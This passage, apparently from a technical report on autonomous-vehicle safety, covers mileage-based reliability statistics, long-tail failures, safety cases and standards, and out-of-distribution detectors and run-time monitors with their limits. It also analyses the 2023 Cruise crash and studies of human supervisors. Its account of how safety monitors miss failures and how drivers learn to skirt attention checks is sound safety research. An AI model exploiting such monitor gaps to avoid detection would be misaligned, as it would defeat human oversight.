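Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by then, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release through test driving alone. Fleets have since grown enough to make the injury and crash figures realistic, but they did much of that driving after release, with paying passengers. *What happened when a heavily tested robotaxi fleet met new situations?* covers their crash record. The human benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched the drivers of 1994 would have been much less safe than those of 2013.

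### Updates, new cities and clusters

The formula treats every mile as a trial of the same car in the same conditions, but companies keep changing their software. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only for the version that did the driving. If the 100 cars received a new version every month, each version would cover about 1.8 million miles. Even if nobody died, this would show only that the death rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate.

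Discarding all the earlier miles seems wasteful when most of the car hasn't changed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, count some of them by a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors start with a limited belief, based for example on simulations and on checks of the car's backup safety systems. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Let θ be the assessors' initial confidence that the death rate is no higher than a target ε. To reach confidence c that the rate is below p, they need approximately this many miles without a death:

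n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε)

Suppose p is the human death rate, ε is a hundredth of it and c is 95%. Assessors who start out 90% confident that the cars meet the target need 69 million test miles, while those who start at 10% need 476 million. Assessors who start at 95% need none, so the evidence behind their initial confidence, θ, deserves at least as much scrutiny as the driving.

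For a new version or a new city, the assessors also need some confidence that the cars will be at least as safe as before. Suppose they began with 90% confidence that the cars met the safety target in city A, and the cars have since driven 69 million miles there without a death. If the assessors are 99% confident that city B is no more dangerous, they need about 19 million more miles there to make the same claim about B. If they are only 80% confident, they need about 170 million, which is more than they needed in A. They can need more miles in B because they began with direct confidence that the cars met the target in A, but for B they have only a comparison with A. A very long record without deaths in A can even increase the miles needed in B, because it is also consistent with A being unusually easy.

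Failures can also come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. In an extreme case, deaths might come only in groups of ten, when a faulty update reaches the whole fleet. For the same average death rate, these disasters would happen a tenth as often as single deaths, so the company would need 2.75 billion miles without a death instead of 275 million.

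When Salako and Zhao allowed for some doubt about whether test outcomes are independent, further failure-free testing raised confidence at first but eventually lowered it. A very long record without failures may mean that the software is reliable, but it may also mean that failures come in rare bursts and none has started yet, or that the tests were too easy. In some of their scenarios, a few isolated failures justify more confidence than none, because they are evidence against bursts. These results take the most pessimistic view that the assessors' beliefs allow, so they are a warning about assuming independence.

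*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows that logs which record failures without their type can support dangerously optimistic conclusions about safety, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Identifying the type correctly takes work. For example, if a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise before recording the braking as a success or a false alarm.

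### Why the long tail matters

Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 dangerous failures in a year, or one every 10,000 miles. In fleet A, ten causes account for 900 of the failures. Fixing those ten leaves 100 failures and raises the average distance between failures to 100,000 miles. In fleet B, every failure has a different cause, so fixing any ten leaves 990 failures and raises the distance to only 10,101 miles. The failure-free-miles calculation can't be used to tell these fleets apart, because it uses only the total failure rate.

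Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that road vehicles may be more like fleet B. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) considers a car that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each appears about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the developers see about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 to 1.01 million miles.

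Real failures probably lie between these extremes. Suppose there are 100,000 causes, and the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Fixing the top ten removes 24% of failures. Fixing the next 990 removes another 38%, and the other 99,000 causes produce the remaining 38%. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", reasonably, because developers publish too little about their failures for outsiders to measure the distribution's shape. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may be economically infeasible.

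A situation can be rare even when everything in it is common. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, then go once the person has crossed or moved away. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. People, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, but the number of such combinations is practically unlimited. Koopman also says that retraining on a known failure doesn't always fix it, and speculates that end-to-end learning is partly responsible. A growing fleet also meets more of these situations, so its incidents can increase even if its failure rate per mile stays the same.

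But failures that look separate may share a cause. Koopman's team found that a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks. Adding more varied data might have fixed the problem for both raincoats and construction vests. If learned models often generalise in this way, fleet B's failures have fewer causes than its incident reports suggest, and each repair prevents more failures.

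### Estimating how often something new will turn up

Developers can use the incidents they have already recorded to estimate the probability that the next one will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is f₁/n, where n is the number of recorded incidents and f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

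To see why, let p_j be the probability that an incident is of kind j. The chance of seeing that kind exactly once in n independent incidents is n p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1). Adding over all kinds and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate:

E(f₁/n) = Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1)

In each term, (1 − p_j)^(n−1) is the chance that kind j does not appear in the first n − 1 incidents, and p_j is the chance that the next incident is of that kind. The sum is therefore exactly the chance that the nth incident is of a kind not seen before. With hundreds of incidents, the difference between n − 1 and n hardly matters.

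The table gives invented counts for two more fleets, each with 200 incidents.

| Times a kind occurred | Kinds in fleet C | Kinds in fleet D |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 4 | 110 |
| **Estimate f₁/n** | **2%** | **55%** |

If both fleets have an incident every 50,000 miles, fleet C should meet a new kind of incident about every 2.5 million miles and fleet D about every 91,000 miles. If engineers fixed every kind seen so far and introduced no new faults, about 2% of fleet C's incidents and 55% of fleet D's would remain. Fleet C would then go 50 times as far between incidents, and fleet D less than twice as far. With 200 incidents, the typical error in these percentages is at most about 5.6 percentage points, based on the limit in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), which is small enough to tell the two fleets apart.

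The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. A company that files every incident under "collision" will never see a new kind, but every incident would be new if it also sorted them by the street, the weather and the colour of the other car. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with 1,533 short recordings from movement sensors that two people wore. Sorting by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. The share of the data in kinds with few examples rose each time. With still finer categories, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

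Pal and colleagues found a similar 95% among 275 hospital admissions and took the match as evidence that the method applies widely. The match is weak evidence, because sorting so few admissions by detailed diagnosis would leave most diagnoses with only a few examples anyway. A fleet operator should define its categories before counting, ideally so that one repair deals with one category.

Clusters distort this calculation too. If a storm strands 100 of fleet D's cars and the company logs 100 incidents of one kind, the estimate falls from 55% (110/200) to 37% (110/300), although the engineers have learned nothing about other hazards. Counting the storm as one incident avoids this. The estimate also applies only to the conditions that produced the incidents, so counts from a summer in Phoenix don't show how often a winter in Boston would bring something new. It doesn't measure harm either,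 since the 2% in fleet C could include all the fatal crashes. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each kind by its consequences, but this requires guessing the consequences of kinds that nobody has seen.

### Arguing from more than a count

Civil aviation faced the same difficulty in the 1990s. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) recounts that the failure rates required of aircraft were far too low to confirm with an affordable amount of testing, so confidence had to come partly from other evidence. Engineers bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with documents supporting each step.

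A safety case for a robotaxi might include the claim that the car is acceptably safe around cyclists within its operational design domain (ODD). This could rest on two narrower claims, that the perception system detects cyclists early enough and that the planner leaves them enough room. Detection tests by day and night would support the first, and closed-loop tests would support the second. The case would also have to include its assumptions, for instance that cyclists use lights after dark. An assessor who knows how many cyclists ride without lights can then challenge that assumption without disputing the whole case.

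Hodge and colleagues say that developers must get the safety case approved before deployment and maintain it throughout the system's life. The system has to keep checking its safety requirements in use and log any violation, because a violation can invalidate the case. If the cars start failing to detect unlit cyclists, the company has to improve the detector or narrow the operational design domain (ODD), for example by not driving after dusk.

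Some companies start with a few vehicles and use their safe operation to justify a larger fleet, a practice safety researchers call confidence bootstrapping. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* cites an argument that this approach is inevitable, because claims of very high safety have a non-negligible chance of being wrong. Gradual release limits how many people are exposed if such a claim is wrong, but people on the streets where the first vehicles operate still bear that risk.

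### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, sets no pass mark such as a number of miles. UL published it in 2020 and released a third edition in 2023. Developers have to define the ODD and argue that the vehicle remains acceptably safe if it leaves the ODD. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they must also use safety performance indicators and feedback from the field to deal with a changing world and rare events that nobody foresaw. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case. If a developer claims that its car fails to detect at most one cyclist in a million, it has to count the failures, and too many would refute the claim even if no cyclist was harmed.

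In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must later confirm, replace or withdraw. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes it as a framework for making convincing safety claims about AI, and as an extension of ISO 21448 and the older standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI components inside the vehicle, so it treats unfamiliar inputs largely as a question about data. Developers specify the inputs a component must handle, check how well their datasets cover them, and plan how to find gaps once the vehicle is in use.

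Engineers can trace conventional aviation software back to written requirements, but nobody can do this for the millions of numbers in a neural network. What the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls learning assurance therefore examines the data and the training process, to justify confidence that the model will work on new inputs within its domain. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) lists it as one of four parts of EASA's early guidance, alongside trustworthiness analysis, explainability and safety risk mitigation. In its 2020 roadmap, EASA expected fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. It opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposals for AI in November 2025.

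Kaakai and colleagues wrote their account of ODDs for an aviation standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE were jointly drafting. They say that a learned model has to generalise only within its own domain and should not process inputs from outside it. The component that contains the model has to detect and handle those inputs, and the larger aircraft system handles whatever lies outside the component's domain. In the earlier take-off example, the component would need another method for airfields below sea level.

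This division works only if the component recognises which inputs it should withhold from the model. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a data error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet, which is outside the take-off domain, into 2,000 feet, an ordinary value inside it, so a range check would miss the error. In Valentin's example, a network estimates an aircraft's position on a runway and should reject images taken more than 10 metres to the side or at an angle of more than 15°. A developer can specify those two limits, but can't list every lighting condition and object that might appear in the picture. *Can a system tell while running that it is outside its envelope?* covers attempts to detect them anyway.

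### Can a safety case justify a decision already taken?

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the product. Critics such as Nancy Leveson argue that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. They may end up defending a decision that managers have already made. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes an example. A Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that the work had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

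Defenders of safety cases reply that this is a fault of bad ones, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to criticise. Newer methods try to make such criticism part of the safety case itself. Assurance 2.0, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* mentions alongside the standards, requires authors to explicitly address "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. For the cyclist claim, one defeater could be that every cyclist in the tests wore bright clothing. The authors would have to answer it with new tests or record it in the case as an open doubt.

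This reply is persuasive only if independent assessors can add their own defeaters and hold up a release, because a company working alone could list only the objections it knows how to answer. Koopman (2025) raises a more basic problem in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*. A British defence standard defines a safety case in terms of "a given operating environment", and he asks whether that definition still works when the environment keeps changing and nobody can define it completely. Performance indicators help with this if the company decides before release which readings would make it take its cars off the road, because after release it would risk losing passengers and revenue by setting a strict limit.

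## Can a system tell while running that it is outside its envelope?

Engineers can't write a check for every strange object or lighting condition, so they try to detect unfamiliar inputs statistically. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It is one kind of run-time monitor, a component that checks a system in use and signals when the system may be outside its design envelope.

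### Five ways to score an input

The simplest detector uses the probabilities that a classifier already produces, and flags an image if the highest of them is low. The trouble, as with the horse-drawn carriage, is that classifiers are often confident about things they have never seen. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that the probabilities ignore part of the available information, because they depend only on the differences between the class scores z_j. Scores of 10, 4 and 3 give a top probability of 99.7%, and so do scores of 3, −3 and −4, although every score in the second set is much lower. Their alternative, called the energy, keeps the overall level:

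E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_j)

Familiar images tend to have lower energy. Here the energy is −10.0 for the first set and −3.0 for the second. In a real example from the paper, a network was 100% confident about a familiar kind of photograph and 99% confident about an image of a house number, which matched none of its classes. The energies differed more than the confidences did, at −11.2 for the photograph and −7.1 for the house number.

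A third score measures how far an input is from the training data. The distance between raw pixels means little, so engineers use the network's features, the internal numbers it computes before choosing a class. If feature k had mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k in training, and has the value h_k now, then

D² = Σ ((h_k − μ_k) / σ_k)²

A feature one standard deviation from its mean adds 1 to the total, and a feature five standard deviations away adds 25. The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for correlations between features.

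Reconstruction error comes from a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild training images. It should rebuild an ordinary street well and a horse-drawn carriage badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar input. According to Hodge and colleagues, this method works less well for inputs near the edge of the training data.

The last method trains several models and measures how much they disagree. Copies that differ only in their random seed often disagree on unfamiliar pictures, as the ObjectNet results showed. But if all the copies learned the same shortcut, they will all give the same wrong answer. Hodge and colleagues consider such ensembles inadequate for most safety-critical uses at run time.

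### How good is a detector?

Researchers usually report two measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD input as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The other is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Testers set the threshold so the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then measure the percentage of normal inputs it flags.

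Some papers define the second measure the other way round. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal images, then count the OOD images it wrongly accepts. Over six collections of unfamiliar images, a detector based on confidence accepted 51% of them and one based on energy accepted 33%, while the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. When they also trained the network on a large set of unrelated images as examples of the unfamiliar, the share accepted fell to 3.3%. This improvement depends on the unfamiliar images the system meets in use resembling those examples.

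The energy score does not always outperform other scores. Hodge and colleagues describe a later comparison by Averly and Chao in which no score was best for every dataset and model, and plain confidence did best overall. An engineer therefore can't assume that the top detector in a published ranking will be the best one for a particular car.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD frames and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, and one frame in 10,000 is OOD. A million frames contain 100 OOD frames, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 normal frames, which is 49,995. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms are correct, or about one in 500.

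At ten frames a second, this detector would give a false alarm every two seconds on average, which is too often for a car to pull over each time. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag only about one in 10,500 normal frames. The AUROC and the false-alarm rate don't show this problem because neither depends on how common OOD frames are.

Combining frames helps a great deal if the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only when the detector flags at least eight of the ten frames in a second. False alarms would occur in fewer than two of every billion normal seconds, and the monitor would detect 98.8% of OOD situations that last the whole second. However, waiting for more frames delays the alarm, and a car at 30 mph travels about 9 metres between the first frame and the eighth.

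Neighbouring frames are not independent. If sun glare makes the detector flag one, it will probably flag the next nine too. Suppose that glare or something similar does this in one normal second in 1,000, and that one second in 10,000 is OOD. About one alarm in 11 is then correct, which is much better than one in 500, but a false alarm about every 17 minutes is still too frequent for a taxi service.

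The time window a monitor should use depends on how quickly conditions change. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot must detect at once, with plant growth around an agricultural robot, which shifts the data over weeks. Sinha and colleagues say a monitor must also distinguish occasional errors from consistent ones. A drone can survive an occasional missed detection, but a vision system trained on daytime images will keep making mistakes at night.

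### Why no detector works for every shift

Better scores cannot completely solve the problem. Zhen Fang and others proved in 2022 that OOD detection cannot be learned under some fairly general conditions. A detector's developers have samples of normal data, but none of the OOD data it will receive. If the same input can occur in both normal and OOD data, no rule can always classify it correctly.

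Detection can also be impossible when normal and OOD inputs never overlap. A city might have so many kinds of vehicle that the training data include only half of them. The other half might also be normal, or they might be new kinds that the detector should flag. The training data could be the same in either case, so the detector would behave the same way and make many mistakes in at least one of them. More data would settle the question for this city, but another city could always have still more kinds of vehicle.

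Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They showed that without further assumptions, detection can remain impossible even if the amount of training data may depend on the situation instead of being fixed in advance. This disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper.

They also showed that detection is possible if every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every normal one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill in the normal region. If that region has a limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, but the number may be impractically large. Dividing the range of each feature in half gives four cells to cover for two features, but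 about 10³⁰ for 100.

The assumption of a minimum distance is reasonable for a house number among photographs of animals, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such favourable conditions may explain why detectors do well on benchmarks. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also found that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. But on a street, the difference that matters can be tiny, as with the stop sign in a construction worker's hand. Hodge and colleagues list such inputs, which look familiar but mean something different, among the field's open problems.

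The theorems therefore show that developers have to specify which kinds of shift a detector covers, and can't guarantee that it will detect "anything unusual". This doesn't mean that detectors are useless.

### A guarantee with a condition

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold so that errors have a known maximum rate, whichever model produces the scores. Engineers set aside n labelled examples, called the calibration set, that played no part in training. For each one they compute a score that is high when the model fits the correct answer badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave that answer. If they can tolerate an error rate of α, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position k as the threshold:

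k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new image, the system outputs every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. The output might be "pedestrian or cyclist" instead of a single label, and a cautious planner can then allow for both. The guarantee is that

Pr(the correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the new example comes from the same source, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

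The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, but a carriage that appears after 99 images of ordinary traffic violates it, and the score of its correct label could be the highest every time. So the guarantee does not hold for the inputs that an OOD detector is meant to catch. Sinha and colleagues likewise argue that measures of confidence in general are hard to keep accurate when the distribution shifts.

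Even without a distribution shift, the guarantee applies only on average, so a system can meet the 95% target and still fail every time at roadworks.

### Watching for failure instead of novelty

An unusual input is often harmless. Sinha and colleagues compare a delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away with one that fails to detect a nearby tree. Only missing the tree is likely to cause a crash, even though the bird may be the more unusual input. They argue that engineers should therefore ask whether the whole system is about to fail, rather than whether one component has received an unusual input.

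Whether a system can tell that it is outside its envelope depends on what it is doing. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres a second and needs 15 metres to stop. If a tree first comes into view 40 metres ahead, the drone can fail to detect it for 2.5 seconds and still stop in time. If the tree is 15 metres ahead, a single missed frame could cause a collision. An input detector would give both images the same score if they looked equally unfamiliar.

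Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "OOD" as a synonym for "unsafe" and judge a system's safety by the accuracy of its OOD detector. A system can also fail on a familiar input, which an OOD detector is not designed to flag.

Monitors for robot arms increasingly check behaviour as well as images. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, presents a monitor called Sentinel that checks for two kinds of failure. In the first, the policy becomes erratic and its actions become inconsistent from one moment to the next. In the second, its actions are consistent but it makes no progress, for example because the arm has stalled, so a test of consistency alone would miss the failure. Erratic behaviour can be hard to recognise, because a good policy may have several ways to do a task, such as reaching round either side of a cup.

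*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a monitor that scores a surgical robot's recent observations and actions together and raises an alarm if they differ too much from successful runs. Conformal prediction is a suitable way to set the threshold for such a monitor. If engineers record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and use the highest of those as the threshold, a new successful run under the same conditions has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Because each run counts as one example, the frames within it need not be independent. This guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor will catch, and a robot that fails while moving normally may never trigger the alarm.

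*ReAP* (2026), which its developers also deployed on a real robot, predicts the risk of a particular action instead of recognising failures in images. This is closer to what Sinha and colleagues ask for, because the same scene can be safe for one action and dangerous for another. However, a learned risk predictor can itself meet situations unlike its training data, and Sinha and colleagues say that many early monitors of whole systems were heuristic or impossible to verify under a shift. It makes sense to use both kinds of monitor, with checks that rely on different sensors or methods. For instance, a robot could compare its learned grasp with one from a classical algorithm and leave the object alone if the two differ widely.

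### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system has a fallback that is safer than carrying on. A robot arm can often stop, but a drone with a failing vision system still has to land, and Sinha and colleagues warn that it might do so on a busy road.

For cars, the usual goal is a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the term is misleading. It means a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk may not be minimal. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend has reached this state but may still be hit from behind.

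Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, had five fallback "degraded states" for its cars, according to an investigation report it made public (Cruise, 2024). In the mildest, the car could finish its shift. In the third, it pulled over at a safe place by the road. In the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, and in the fifth it stopped quickly in its own lane. The manoeuvres get simpler as the car loses abilities, which is sensible when a component breaks. Choosing between them is harder when every component works but the software has misunderstood the situation.

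Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses large general-purpose models to generate fallback plans while the robot is operating and accepts those that do not come close to a known failure. This gives the robot more options, but an accepted plan can still lead to a failure nobody has identified.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. Both set off when the light turned green. A pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

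The report Cruise published contains a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table combines timings from that analysis with the timeline Koopman drew up from the same report. Time zero is when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
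| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

The software tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. About 4.8 seconds before the second impact, its predictions were consistent with a collision between her and the Nissan. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not what would happen if they hit each other.

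After the first collision, the software repeatedly lost track of the pedestrian. It eventually braked because it detected occupied space ahead, although it no longer recognised her as a pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. It also concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her, since people take more than a second to react. Koopman is more critical, pointing out that the car had accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane and that companies promote these cars as reacting faster than people.

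The car alone caused what happened next. Its collision monitor correctly detected an impact, but the choice of response depended on where the impact was. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, and the monitor wrongly located her at the side of the car. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to move the car out of traffic after a side collision.

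The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move, but an error in its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the spot as suitable for stopping. After less than a tenth of a second at rest, the car set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

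The car finally stopped because a monitor detected that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The woman's body had caused the difference by resisting the car's movement, but the monitor had no information about a person, and the software treated the difference as a vehicle fault. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed. It concluded that the root cause of the second movement was the system's misclassification of the collision as a side impact, and that the map error was a contributing factor. It also said that an attentive human driver would have realised an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

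A better OOD detector would have made little difference after the impact, because the car had already detected a problem. Another alarm would have helped only if it had kept the car still. Cruise's engineers had designed the collision software to treat anything that was not a vehicle as if it might be a person, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not matter. The fallback failed because it needed an accurate position and an accurate map, and the software had neither.

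Cruise then made things worse by not mentioning the dragging when it briefed officials the next day. Staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event, but in three of the meetings connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its dealings with regulators, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the briefings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, but did not find that employees had deliberately misled regulators. It had not interviewed the regulators. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

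Koopman argues that after losing track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit, the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. This rule would have prevented the dragging, and waiting would have done little harm. Waiting after every false alarm would do much more harm, because a stationary car can block an ambulance or a line of traffic. The rule is therefore practical only if the fleet's monitors are accurate and someone is available to answer quickly, which *What can human supervisors make up for, and what do they hide?* considers.

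## What can human supervisors make up for, and what do they hide?

People support autonomous systems in three roles. A person on board, such as a safety driver in a test car, watches the road and must take over when the system goes wrong. A remote assistant answers questions that vehicles send to an office, and Koopman's rule for cars that have probably hit someone relies on these staff. Other people supply corrections, for example by steering the car back on course or redrawing its planned path, which engineers use to train the next version.

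### Taking over from a machine that nearly always works

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants and flight decks, explains why taking over is so difficult. Designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, then leave the operators with the tasks the designers could not automate. Controlling the process by hand takes skills that fade without practice. A former expert who has spent months watching may therefore be clumsy just when something has gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual.

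Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has only minimal information to act on.

Supervisors find it hard to stay attentive. Citing vigilance experiments by Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge concluded that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour but still caught most of them, so "impossible" is too strong. But catching most of a car's dangerous mistakes is not enough for a safety driver.

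The final irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely practise taking over. Suppose a person drives 12,000 miles a year in a car that needs the driver to take over every 1,000 miles. The driver practises about once a month. If engineers make the car a hundred times more reliable, the driver practises about once every eight years.

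### How drivers supervise in practice

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two studies, each a month long, by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT. In one, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than when driving unassisted. Drivers in the last of three groups were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the automation.

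In the other study, 14 people drove a 2020 Tesla for about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to silence a reminder before it escalated, usually by nudging the wheel. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the reminders. The samples are small and the cars are old, but the result suggests that steering-wheel pressure may be an unreliable measure of attention.

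Drivers can fail to act even when they are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers and highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of 76 drivers who faced one of these obstacles, 21 hit it while looking at it. Only drivers with high trust in the system crashed, and requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded. Those who crashed seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

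The time people need to take control from an automated vehicle varies widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews experiments whose mean takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds. People tend to respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they are doing a demanding secondary task.

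A warning helps if it comes early enough. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes a simulator experiment with 72 people in which the probability of a collision was 6% with timely warnings and up to 52% without them. But a system can warn the driver only if it detects that it is failing. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, engineers drove two real cars into situations where their lane-keeping failed. The warnings came on average 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Uber's operator in Tempe got no warning when the emergency began.

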